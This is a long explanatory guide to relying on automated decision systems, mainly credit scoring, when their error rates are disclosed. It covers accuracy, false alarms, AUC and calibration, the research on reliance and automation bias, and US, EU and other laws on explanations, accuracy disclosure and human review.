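# How to rely on automated decision systems when their error rates are disclosed

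## Automated decisions, the people who use them, and what reliance means

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score or recommendation that staff use to make one. Banks use these systems to decide who gets a loan, benefit agencies to flag possibly fraudulent claims, courts to rate a defendant's risk of reoffending, and hospitals to read scans. All of these systems make mistakes, and for some of them the developer, the operator or an outside tester publishes a measure of how often, such as an accuracy of 90% or a false alarm rate of 5%. The figure describes the system's performance over many people, but a loan officer or applicant has to decide what to do with one output about one person.

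Getting from the figure to that decision takes both arithmetic and psychology. The two fields use some of the same words for different things, so the terms need some care. The main example is credit.

### From data to decision

A lender's system takes in data about the applicant, such as income, existing debts and repayment history. A statistical model, fitted to the records of past borrowers, turns the data into a score, often an estimate of the chance that the applicant will default (fail to repay). The system then turns the score into an output by comparing it with a threshold, a cut-off the lender picks. With a threshold of 20%, an applicant who scores 23% gets a flag, "likely to default", and one who scores 17% does not. A flag is any output against the person. Statisticians call it a positive result.

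The model and the threshold are separate choices. A lender can keep the same model but lower the threshold for refusing a loan from a 20% predicted risk of default to 15%. It will then refuse many more people, including more who would have defaulted and more who would have repaid.

Lenders respond to the flag in different ways. Some automate the decision fully, so the refusal goes out without an employee opening the file. Others automate only the clear cases, for instance by approving everyone below 10% and refusing everyone above 30%, and refer the borderline files to an underwriter, an employee who assesses applications. At others, the software only advises, and a loan officer sees the score and decides every case. Advisory systems are common in high-stakes decisions. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of clinicians making a diagnosis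 and judges setting bail, who can override the system (depart from its output) and are responsible for the result.

A published error rate for the software alone describes a lender's actual decisions only if those decisions are fully automated. If an underwriter decides borderline applications, or an officer decides all of them, the lender's error rate also depends on what those employees do with the software's output.

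The officer has to decide whether to act on the system's output. The applicant usually sees that output after the decision, and has to decide whether to accept the refusal as correct and move on, or to ask for a review, correct a record or apply elsewhere. The officer sees hundreds of outputs and can form a view of how often the system is wrong. The applicant sees only one, but he knows his own finances and would notice at once if the file listed a debt he paid off two years ago. Research has mostly addressed the officer's question. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) collects definitions of reliance from the literature, and in all of them the user is the person who makes the final decision.

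### Errors and the figures that describe them

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan and 100 of them would default if they got it. The base rate is how common the predicted outcome is among the people assessed, so here it is 10%.

A false alarm occurs when the system flags someone it should have cleared, such as an applicant who is refused a loan but would have paid every instalment. If the system flags 90 of the 900 good borrowers, its false alarm rate is 10%. A miss occurs when the system clears someone it should have flagged, and the lender loses money on the loan. If 30 of the 100 future defaulters get through, the miss rate is 30%. The two rates have different denominators, good borrowers for false alarms and defaulters for misses. Accuracy, the share of all outputs that are correct, is 88% in this example (70 correct flags and 810 correct clearances out of 1,000). None of these figures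 is the chance that a particular flag is correct.

Stated accuracy is the performance reported to the user, such as the 88% given in the officer's manual. Observed accuracy is the performance the user sees at work. If the officer learns the outcomes of her first fifty files and finds that the system was wrong on ten, its observed accuracy is 80%. The gap between the two may be chance, since fifty files is a small sample, or the applicants may have changed since the system was tested. The officer's sample also leaves out the applicants she refused, because she never learns which of them would have repaid.

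### Reliance is behaviour, trust is an attitude

Relying on a system means acting on its output. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022), a paper on explainable AI, defines reliance as behaviour that follows from the system's advice. It takes its definition of trust from Lee and See's 2004 work on automation, which describes trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. An observer can see reliance directly, for example by checking whether an officer refused an applicant after the system flagged them, but needs a questionnaire to measure trust.

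Researchers have often measured reliance and reported it as trust. Scharowski and colleagues compare two experiments. In the first, Lai and Tan asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones, and reported how often they followed the machine's prediction as a measure of trust. In the second, Cheng and colleagues used a survey scale to measure trust in a university admissions algorithm. Explanations raised "trust" in the hotel experiment but not in the admissions one. These results are compatible if the first experiment measured people's behavior and the second measured their feelings.

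A person can trust a source of advice without relying on it, or rely on it without trusting it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who distrusts an adviser but concludes that the advice is the best option available, or who trusts the adviser but rejects one piece of advice as mistaken. An applicant who thinks the lender's software is rubbish, but has no time to contest the refusal, still relies on it. Schoeffer and colleagues describe trust as neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence affects the decision.

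People's ratings of their own reliance are loosely linked to their behaviour. In an experiment with advice from a language model, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between participants' self-rated reliance, measured on a scale of trust and intentions, and their tendency to follow the recommendations. The ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A bank that surveys its officers about their confidence in the scoring system will learn something about how they use it, but should still look at what they do with the flags.

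### When the person and the system disagree

How much staff rely on a system is different from how well they rely on it. By a common definition, appropriate reliance means agreeing with the system when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) quotes this definition but criticizes the literature for never defining the term clearly. Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate the difference between the amount and quality of reliance with ten yes-or-no decisions and a system that gets seven right. Someone who follows every recommendation also gets seven right, and someone who overrides every one gets three. Two people who each follow seven recommendations rely on the system equally, but one could get all ten decisions right by overriding the three bad recommendations, while the other could get only four right by following those three and overriding three good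 ones.

Users don't know which recommendations are wrong, so the definition describes an ideal they can approach only as far as they can tell good recommendations from bad ones. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors from systematic ones. If the errors have no pattern that a person could detect, the best policy is to always follow the system when it is better than the person on average, and never follow it when it is worse. Judging case by case helps only when some errors are systematic. For example, an officer who knows that the model handles seasonal income badly has a reason to doubt its recommendations for applicants with that kind of income.

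To see how well people make such judgements, Schemmer and colleagues have them decide twice. In their experiment participants read a hotel review, classified it as genuine or fake, then saw the system's answer and could change their own. Comparing the two decisions with the truth gives four cases in which person and system disagreed at first. Take an officer who reads a file, means to approve the loan, and then sees a flag:

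| After seeing the flag, the officer | The applicant would repay (the flag is wrong) | The applicant would default (the flag is right) |
|---|---|---|
| still approves | rightly keeps her view | wrongly refuses to switch (under-reliance) |
| changes to a refusal | wrongly drops her view (over-reliance) | rightly switches |

The same cases arise, with approval and refusal swapped, when the officer intends to refuse and the system clears the applicant. In each row of the table, the officer does the same thing with the same information, and whether it is right depends only on what the applicant would go on to do. An experimenter knows that in advance, but a lender eventually finds out only for the top row, because in the bottom row it made no loan.

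The four cases leave out every file on which the officer and the system agreed from the start. If an officer already meant to approve an applicant and the system then cleared them, her approval looks like reliance, but she would have approved without the system. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) therefore hold, in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, that reliance cannot be inferred from such cases. Schemmer and colleagues also exclude cases in which a person abandons a view that the system has just confirmed, since that is hard to describe as any kind of reliance.

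Of the 22 experimental studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, ten use the four cases, and another ten use an older scheme that compares only the advice, the final decision and the truth. Under the older scheme, an officer who makes the same mistake as the system before seeing its advice is counted as over-relying on it. That seems wrong, or at least unhelpful, because the system did not change her mind. The difference can be large. If the officer and the system initially agree on 90 of 100 files, and she gives way on five of the other ten, her decisions match the output 95% of the time, but she followed the system in half the cases where they disagreed.

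The four cases require people to make a judgement before they see the advice, and in many workplaces they never do. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes that people can form their own prediction, and finds reliance hard to conceive of otherwise. Schoeffer and colleagues object that real decision-makers often see the task and the advice together, and that a person who has committed to a first answer may stick to it, so asking for one changes the behaviour under study. Both points seem right. If the score is already on the screen when a loan officer opens the file, the lender's records show whether she followed or overrode it, but not whether it changed her mind.

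Writers on this subject also speak of calibrating reliance, which means relying on a system as much as its capabilities warrant. A calibrated score, by contrast, is one whose stated probabilities match what happens, so among applicants with a score of 20%, about 20 in 100 default. Whether a score is calibrated depends on the software and its data, not on what the staff do. Officers can ignore a perfectly calibrated score, or make good use of a badly calibrated one if they have learnt, say, that the true risk is usually double the number on the screen.

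### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

One way reliance goes wrong is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without weighing the other information available. The idea came from aviation research, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes people using automated cues as a shortcut that replaces watchful searching and thinking. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on work done with Mosier, distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In an omission error, people overlook a problem because the automated aid did not detect it, as when an officer passes a forged payslip because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, they follow the aid without checking it or against contrary evidence, as when an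 officer refuses an applicant over a debt although the letter confirming its repayment is in the file.

Complacency is closely related to automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) links it to situations in which several tasks compete for a person's attention. Over-reliance is a broader term than either, since an officer can weigh everything carefully and still follow a wrong output. People can also show automation bias without having a high opinion of the system. Skitka's participants underestimated their aid's reliability but still followed about four in six of its wrong instructions, even when instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted them.

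Algorithm aversion has the opposite effect. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a statistical algorithm that predicts better. Participants were especially likely to do this after watching the algorithm perform, even when they had seen it beat the human, because they lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), the same researchers described the phenomenon more broadly, as a failure to use algorithms after learning that they are imperfect. This broader description covers disclosure, since anyone who reads a published error rate learns that the system is imperfect before seeing it make a mistake. The 2015 result concerns people who watched the algorithm at work, so it does not show whether reading an error rate puts people off as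 much as seeing a mistake.

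## Finding out what lenders and agencies must disclose

When a bank refuses someone a loan, the applicant can usually find out why, but can seldom find out how often the system behind the decision is wrong. Most disclosure laws give applicants a right to the reasons. Where a law requires an accuracy figure, the developer must normally give it to the lender or agency that uses the system, and the applicant never sees it. There are exceptions, and the rules vary by country and, within the United States, by state. As of December 2026, Colorado and California are about to apply new rules on automated decisions, and the European Union has just begun to apply a new directive on consumer credit.

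### Whether software played a part

US federal credit law does not generally require lenders to disclose that software made or influenced a decision, although an applicant can guess that it did from a letter that quotes his credit score. Some states have begun to require disclosure. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which covers decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, requires a business to notify people before it uses an automated decision system to "materially influence" a decision about credit, housing, employment or another listed subject. A prominent public posting or a link near the application form is enough, so an applicant may have to look for the notice.

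He learns more if the decision goes against him. Within 30 days the lender must describe in plain language what it decided and what part the system played, and explain how to ask for more. He can then request the system's name, version number and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used, and get whatever of these details the developer has supplied. The name and version are worth requesting because an adviser or journalist can use them to look for test results and complaints about the same product. The same duties apply if the lender offers him terms so much worse than those similar applicants get that they limit his access to credit.

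To "materially influence" a decision, an output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking applicants. It is unclear whether this covers an officer who sees a score but would have reached the same decision without it. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), the October draft of the state's implementing rules presumed influence whenever the decision-maker saw the output and the decision matched it, unless the business proved otherwise. By contrast, Von Felten and colleagues refuse to infer reliance from agreement in experiments.

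Only the lender can collect evidence of what the officer would have done anyway, so a regulator who waited for that evidence could rarely enforce the rule. Business groups still object. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce to narrow the presumption. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) describes the same dispute at the public hearing that month.

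California's rules also apply from 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two states and explains that California's rules cover fewer systems but require a fuller notice. They cover only systems that substantially replace human decision-making, so they do not apply if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, weighs it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. They also exclude businesses below certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million. A covered business must give notice by the time it collects the data, and must describe which categories of information affect the output, how it uses the output and what part a human plays. Many loan applicants will not get this notice, because California's privacy act exempts data governed by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law that covers most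 of what banks collect from their customers.

The two definitions give different results for some of the lenders described earlier. If a lender sends refusals without an employee opening the file, its system meets both definitions. If an officer sees the score and then properly examines every file, the system doesn't meet California's definition but probably meets Colorado's. If a lender automates only the clear cases, its system can meet California's definition for some applicants and not for others.

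The Colorado Act protects people who claim benefits less than its wording suggests. It lists public benefits among its subjects, but Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Law considers state and local governments exempt. The Act also excludes fraud prevention, so a county agency that flags a claim as likely fraud would fall outside the Act on both grounds.

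The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires public bodies and companies to tell people about fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Under Article 15, anyone can ask whether an organisation has made such a decision about them. Australia's new duty is more modest. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions computer programs make or substantially contribute to, and what kinds of personal information the programs use. An applicant can learn from the policy that his bank scores people, but nothing about his own application.

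Only the attorney general can enforce the Colorado Act, and it is uncertain how soon that will happen. The Act gives applicants no new right to sue. The state adopted its implementing rules on 19 November 2026, but the AI company xAI has challenged the Act in federal court. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to seek an injunction, and the attorney general cannot enforce the Act until 14 days after the court rules on that motion. The state has also said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations", a phrase Crenshaw criticises because the state has not defined it. Applicants can still make requests from 1 January, but a lender that ignores them may face no immediate consequence.

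### The reasons for the outcome

For a loan applicant in the United States, the most useful document is the adverse action notice. Under Regulation B, which implements the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses, it must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that he can ask for them. He then has 60 days to ask, and the lender has 30 days to answer. A reason such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" can be specific enough if it is the real reason, but "You did not reach our qualifying score" is not.

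The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds a second set of rights when the lender has relied on a report from a credit bureau. The lender must name the bureau and disclose any credit score it used, with the main factors that counted against the applicant. The applicant can get a free copy of the report if he asks within 60 days, and can dispute anything inaccurate in it. The bureau must then investigate, normally within 30 days. Suppose the bureau's file still lists a debt that the applicant paid off two years ago. He learns from the reasons that the lender thought he owed too much, and he can see in the bureau's report which debt the lender counted.

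The reasons for a decision are fairly easy to extract from a scorecard that adds up points, but much harder to extract from a model with thousands of interacting inputs. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, published a circular on this problem. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* (2022), a law firm's summary, reports that lenders had to give precise reasons even if their models were too opaque for them to identify those reasons. In a second circular, the CFPB warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on a sample form when the true reason was something else.

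The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. Lenders' duties remain, because they come from the statute and Regulation B, which the circulars only interpreted. The withdrawal may not be permanent. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the agency's statement that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final" and reports its decision not to enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn interpretations in court. Applicants can still insist on specific reasons, but they are less likely to get help from the federal regulator if a lender blames its software.

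Applicants still have a right to the reasons for an adverse decision after the 2026 changes to Regulation B, though headlines could suggest otherwise. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule in effect since 21 July, amends the provisions on disparate impact, on discouraging people from applying, and on special credit programs for disadvantaged groups, but not those on adverse action notices. Disparate impact means harm to a protected group from a practice that looks neutral. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*, the new rule treats the Act as imposing no liability for it. Lenders therefore have one less legal reason to measure whether their errors fall more heavily on some groups than on others.

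A refused applicant in Colorado may get a single letter that serves both federal and state law, because under the Colorado Act a lender's federal notice is sufficient if it also contains everything the state requires. The American Financial Services Association, a lenders' trade body, welcomed the August draft rules' specific standards for this in its *AFSA Comment Letter Colorado ADMT Proposed Rules* (2026), but Legal 500 reports that financial firms at the October hearing still feared duplicate or conflicting duties. According to the National Law Review, the October draft required a business's rejection notice to give the principal reasons, disclose any score or inference it used and the data behind it, identify any factor that disqualified the person automatically, and say what was missing if the file was incomplete. That would give an applicant considerably more to check than the usual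 short list of federal reasons.

Those drafts also put pressure on the companies that sell the software. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, a law firm's note on the August version, points out that a business unable to explain the principal reasons for an adverse result would be in breach. An employer, or by the same logic a lender, could not safely use a product whose vendor couldn't supply those reasons. This is close to the position in the CFPB's withdrawn circular, but at state level.

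In Europe, Article 15 of the GDPR similarly entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about ten euros a month because an automated assessment rated the customer's credit as too poor. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data, and that a complex formula would not meet this requirement. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough, for instance that the same person would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the authority or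 court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

Since 20 November 2026, national laws implementing the European Union's new Consumer Credit Directive have added a right specific to lending. If a lender assesses creditworthiness by automated processing of personal data, the consumer can demand a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The directive does not mention error rates, although "risks" could be read to include the risk of error. Article 86 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, will also give people a right to an explanation of the role that a "high-risk" system played in a decision that harms them. Credit scoring and benefit eligibility both count as high-risk. However, the 2026 Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the rules for these systems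 until 2 December 2027, so an applicant cannot safely rely on Article 86 before then.

### How accurate the system is

The AI Act also contains the clearest accuracy duty in any of these laws. Under Articles 13 and 15, the provider of a high-risk system must state the system's level of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how well the system performs for particular groups of people. The lender or agency receives these instructions, while a refused applicant gets an explanation under Article 86 that contains no accuracy figure. These duties also now start on 2 December 2027.

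As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act requires providers of most high-risk systems to register them in a public European database and to file the instructions for use there. If providers comply, an applicant who knows the system's name could look up its stated accuracy in the database, although nobody has to tell him it is there.

Colorado divides the information in much the same way but doesn't require anyone to disclose figures. A developer must give the business that uses its system a general statement of intended and inappropriate uses, a description of the categories of training data, the system's known limitations, and instructions for monitoring and human review. It must also give notice of updates likely to change the system's performance. A developer could meet the requirement to disclose limitations by writing that the model "may be less reliable for applicants with irregular income",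 without saying how much less. A lender that wants a false alarm rate for seasonal workers will have to negotiate for it in the contract or measure it itself.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends that large American banks validate a model, normally before first use, and then monitor it as products, customers and markets change. The Federal Reserve and two other bank supervisors issued the guidance (SR 26-2) on 17 April to replace guidance from 2011. Validation includes "outcomes analysis", which compares the model's outputs with what happened and so can show whether its scores are calibrated. If the gap exceeds the bank's limits, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild the model. The same principles apply to models bought from vendors, even when the vendor keeps its code and data secret.

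SR 26-2 does not require banks to tell borrowers anything. It is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, it excludes generative and agentic AI, and it "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements". Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law.

A loan officer can still use the guidance to decide what to ask for. She has no personal right to the validation results, but somebody at a large bank has probably produced them, and according to the guidance, people who use a model's output benefit from understanding its limitations. She could ask the model risk team for the latest outcomes analysis, the date of the data, the kinds of applicant it covered and the threshold in use at the time. If the software comes from a vendor, she could ask whether the bank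 tested it on its own customers or accepted the vendor's figures without checking them. In Colorado, an employee who carries out a human review under the new Act is in a stronger position, because the Act's definition of that review requires her to have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of inputs and the principal factors behind it.

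Applicants generally receive reasons and organisations receive information about accuracy, but Colorado's older privacy law is an exception. Rule 9.03 of its profiling regulations requires companies to tell consumers whether they have evaluated the system for accuracy, fairness or bias, and what the outcome was. *4 Colo. Code Regs. § 904-3-9.02* includes lending among the decisions for which consumers can opt out of profiling. Rule 9.03 is a precedent for telling the public about accuracy, but its value to a loan applicant is doubtful. It does not specifically require an error rate, so a company might argue that "we tested the system and found it acceptable" is an outcome. The privacy law also exempts data covered by the Fair Credit Reporting Act, as financial firms noted at the October hearing, and most credit decisions draw on such data.

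There is a case for giving applicants the figures as well, because they have to decide whether to contest a refusal. They can use the reasons for a refusal to find out what to check, but not to judge how likely it is to be mistaken. If applicants knew that a fifth of a lender's refusals were found to be mistaken on review, many would contest refusals they now accept. Published figures would also let journalists and advice agencies compare lenders, which no single applicant can do. Where a bank has already done its outcomes analysis, publishing a summary should cost little.

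However, an error rate is the same for everyone who gets the letter, whereas an applicant can compare a specific reason with his own records. The man with the repaid debt needs to know that the lender counted it, and learning that the system is 88% accurate would not help him. Applicants can also easily mistake the error rate for the chance that their own refusal is wrong. The lender cannot directly observe the number applicants most want, which is the share of refused people who would have repaid. Publishing miss rates for fraud systems might also help people evade them, and the Colorado Act lets businesses withhold information that would compromise fraud prevention.

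These objections are good reasons not to put a bare percentage in every refusal letter. They are weaker against publishing the evaluation itself, including the test population, the date and which outcomes are missing, because advisers and researchers could interpret it for applicants. A lender that offers human review of refusals could also publish how many it reversed. Applicants could understand that figure without any statistics, though it would not be the system's error rate, because people who ask for a review are not a random sample.

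### A route to a human

A person who has the reasons and thinks they are wrong will want someone to look again. American federal credit law gives him a right to dispute the data in a credit report but no right to have a person reconsider the decision. The main legal routes elsewhere are these:

| Law | Who can get a person to look again | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | People with an adverse outcome that a system materially influenced, where a review is commercially reasonable | Starts 1 January 2027, with enforcement subject to the xAI case |
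| California, privacy regulations | People subject to a covered system, if the business offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | Start 1 January 2027 |
| European Union, GDPR Article 22 | People subject to a fully automated decision with significant effects | In force |
| European Union, Consumer Credit Directive | Consumers whose credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data | Applies since 20 November 2026 |
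| United Kingdom, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | People subject to a significant decision with no meaningful human involvement | In force |

Under the Colorado right to review, the reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the available relevant primary evidence, and must not "default to the system output". The Act therefore forbids automation bias on paper, but reviewers may be unable to follow that instruction even when the lender has given it.

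The phrase "to the extent commercially reasonable" weakens the right to a review. *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (National Law Review, 2026) lists factors in the adopted rules that bear on it: the potential harm to the consumer, the cost of the review, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. A company that refuses a review must support its refusal with specific evidence. A mortgage applicant should therefore have a better claim to a review than someone who wants a slightly higher limit on a store card. Both would do well to describe the harm in their requests, because the lender knows least about that factor.

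The applicant can also ask how to correct inaccurate personal data, but the Act does not require a lender to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". He can have the repaid debt removed, but he cannot demand that the lender change a 23% risk of default to 15% because he considers himself reliable. The correction matters mainly if the lender reruns the assessment, and some businesses at the October hearing asked for more flexibility about doing so. The October draft also required a business to suspend the adverse outcome, where possible, while it corrected the data. The American Financial Services Association describes the August draft as allowing ten days to acknowledge a request and 45 days to resolve it. That may be too long for someone buying a house, so it would be sensible to apply elsewhere at the same time.

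California lets a business either allow people to opt out of the automated decision in favour of another process or offer an appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the result. Zweifel-Keegan notes that some uses are exempt, including certain hiring and admissions systems that work as intended and do not unlawfully discriminate. An opt-out helps only before the decision, so it is worth reading the notice at the start of an application.

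Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision with significant effects, with exceptions such as decisions that are necessary for a contract or based on explicit consent. Under those two exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. For years lenders and credit bureaus seemed able to avoid these rules, because the bureau could say that it only produced a score and the lender could say that an employee made the decision.

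The Court of Justice largely closed that gap in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan because of a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, which would tell her only the score and, in outline, how it worked. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. On that reasoning, the bureau owes her the rights that go with such a decision, even though it never decides on a loan. The lender's actual behaviour therefore matters legally. A bureau can argue that lenders do not draw strongly on its score if their officers often depart from it for good reasons, but an officer's involvement will not help the bureau much if nearly everyone with a low score is refused.

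The right to human intervention in the Consumer Credit Directive is now the simplest provision for applicants in the European Union to cite, because it applies whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing, even if an officer made the final decision. Applicants can give their own view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant, where relevant, that it used automated processing and that the applicant has a right to a human assessment.

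Benefit claimants in the United States have to rely on an older ruling, *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the Supreme Court held that a state must give a person notice of its reasons and the chance of a hearing before it stops welfare payments. The ruling does not mention error rates, but it applies however the agency reached its decision. At a hearing, a claimant can ask what evidence supports an automated fraud flag and whether anyone at the agency looked at that evidence before acting.

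## What a disclosed error figure measures and what it leaves out

Suppose a loan officer is comparing two scoring products, one advertised with "accuracy 88%" and the other with "AUC 0.81". She cannot tell from these numbers which product is better, or how far to rely on a flag from either. She first has to find out what each number measures, what the testers counted as an error, whose outcomes they included, and how large and recent the test was. An adviser helping a refused applicant should ask the same questions.

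### Which measure is it?

Overall accuracy is the easiest measure to understand, but it can be very misleading when the outcome is rare. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* (Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner, 2021) uses a German default rate of 2.1% within a year, taken from the credit bureau SCHUFA. A system that approved all of 10,000 such borrowers would make 210 mistakes, so it would be 97.9% accurate but useless, because it would not identify anyone who defaults.

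The false alarm rate and the miss rate show the problem with that system, which has no false alarms but misses every defaulter. The officer needs both rates, since a developer can bring either one down to zero by moving the threshold. She should also check which result the developer calls positive. *Mehr Teilhabe am Kreditmarkt ermöglichen* (Roggemann, Damar-Blanken and colleagues, 2024), a SCHUFA-funded study of access to credit, calls people who were wrongly refused "false negatives" because its positive result is a forecast that the person will repay. If a flag is the positive result, the same people are false positives.

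AUC measures how well a score ranks people, regardless of the threshold. An AUC of 0.81 means that a randomly chosen future defaulter has a worse score than a randomly chosen good payer 81% of the time. Some lenders and bureaus instead report the Gini coefficient, which is 2 × AUC − 1. An AUC of 0.81 and a Gini of 0.62 describe the same performance, although the AUC looks much better.

SCHUFA reported an AUC of 0.81 in a 2019 brochure for the score it sold to banks. The number of wrong decisions a bank makes depends on where it sets its threshold, but the AUC doesn't, so an AUC of 0.81 doesn't mean that 81% of the bank's decisions were right. The table shows three thresholds for 10,000 borrowers, 210 of whom will default, with an AUC of 0.81 in every row. The numbers assume that the scores of defaulters and good payers follow two bell curves of equal width because, according to Rebitschek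 and colleagues, SCHUFA does not provide the data for the full curve of false alarms against misses.

| Threshold | Good payers refused | Defaulters approved | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse only the very worst scores | 196 | 166 | 3.6% |
| Refuse more | 979 | 108 | 10.9% |
| Refuse many | 2,937 | 50 | 29.9% |

The chance that a refused applicant would have repaid also varies, rising from about 80% in the first row to about 95% in the last. An applicant can't work out either of these from the AUC alone. They would need the false alarm rate and miss rate at the bank's threshold, and the base rate.

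Calibration is a separate property. If a system gave every borrower in the example a 2.1% risk of default, its scores would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUC would be 0.5 because it would not distinguish between borrowers. If a programming error doubled every stated risk, the order of the applicants and the AUC would stay the same, but a lender that used the scores to set interest rates would overcharge everyone. An officer deciding which files to read first needs only a good ranking, but she also needs calibrated scores to judge whether a 20% risk is acceptable.

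SCHUFA calculated the 0.81 itself. Rebitschek and colleagues acknowledge that a company might inflate such a figure, though they have no evidence that SCHUFA did. They contrast it with an AUC of 0.68 for COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending, and say the 0.68 comes from independent studies. However, Tim Brennan, the first author of the paper they cite for the 0.68, co-founded the company that developed COMPAS. Checking who ran a test is worthwhile even when someone else has called it independent.

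The 0.81 also describes an older product, since SCHUFA introduced a new score on 17 March 2026 (Huertas, 2026, *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*). The new score runs from 100 to 999 points, and consumers can add up the points for its twelve criteria themselves. SCHUFA calls it completely transparent and says it dropped percentages for clarity. On its page for business customers, SCHUFA promises precise forecasts and regular validation. Elsewhere it reports that independent experts have confirmed the "selectivity" of its methods, meaning their ability to separate good payers from bad, which is what an AUC measures. None of these pages gives an AUC, an error rate or the share of people with a given number of points who default.

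### What counted as an error?

A loan applicant who complains that the system got him wrong may mean that his file contained false data, that the data was correct but the forecast was mistaken, or that the lender's rule was bad. Performance tests normally compare forecasts with outcomes, so they count only mistaken forecasts.

A published error rate can miss a lot of bad data. For example, a loan applicant's file might still list a debt he repaid two years ago. If the lender refuses him because of it, nobody learns whether he would have repaid the new loan, so the test leaves the mistake out. If the system flags him as a risk because of the old debt but he gets the loan anyway, then falls ill and defaults, the testers count the flag as correct even though it was based on false data.

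Roggemann and colleagues collected examples of bad data from interviews with debt advisers, lawyers and others. Criminals had used stolen identities, people had ordered goods online in the name of a spouse, and staff had attached a default to the wrong person's file. SCHUFA told the researchers that 31% of the individual queries it received in 2023 concerned negative entries, and that 15% of those complaints were justified. The 15% is not an error rate for SCHUFA's data, because people who complain are not a random sample. It may also understate the share of complaints that were justified, because SCHUFA checks a disputed entry by sending a questionnaire to the company that reported it, and the researchers warn that such companies are reluctant to admit a mistake.

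Correct data can also lead to a wrong forecast. An applicant may have missed payments because he was in hospital, or because a former partner stopped paying their joint loan. He has since recovered, or the divorce is over, but his file still looks like that of someone who doesn't pay his bills. Roggemann and colleagues list such cases as causes of unjustified refusals, but they accept that even a default with an outside cause carries some information about the future.

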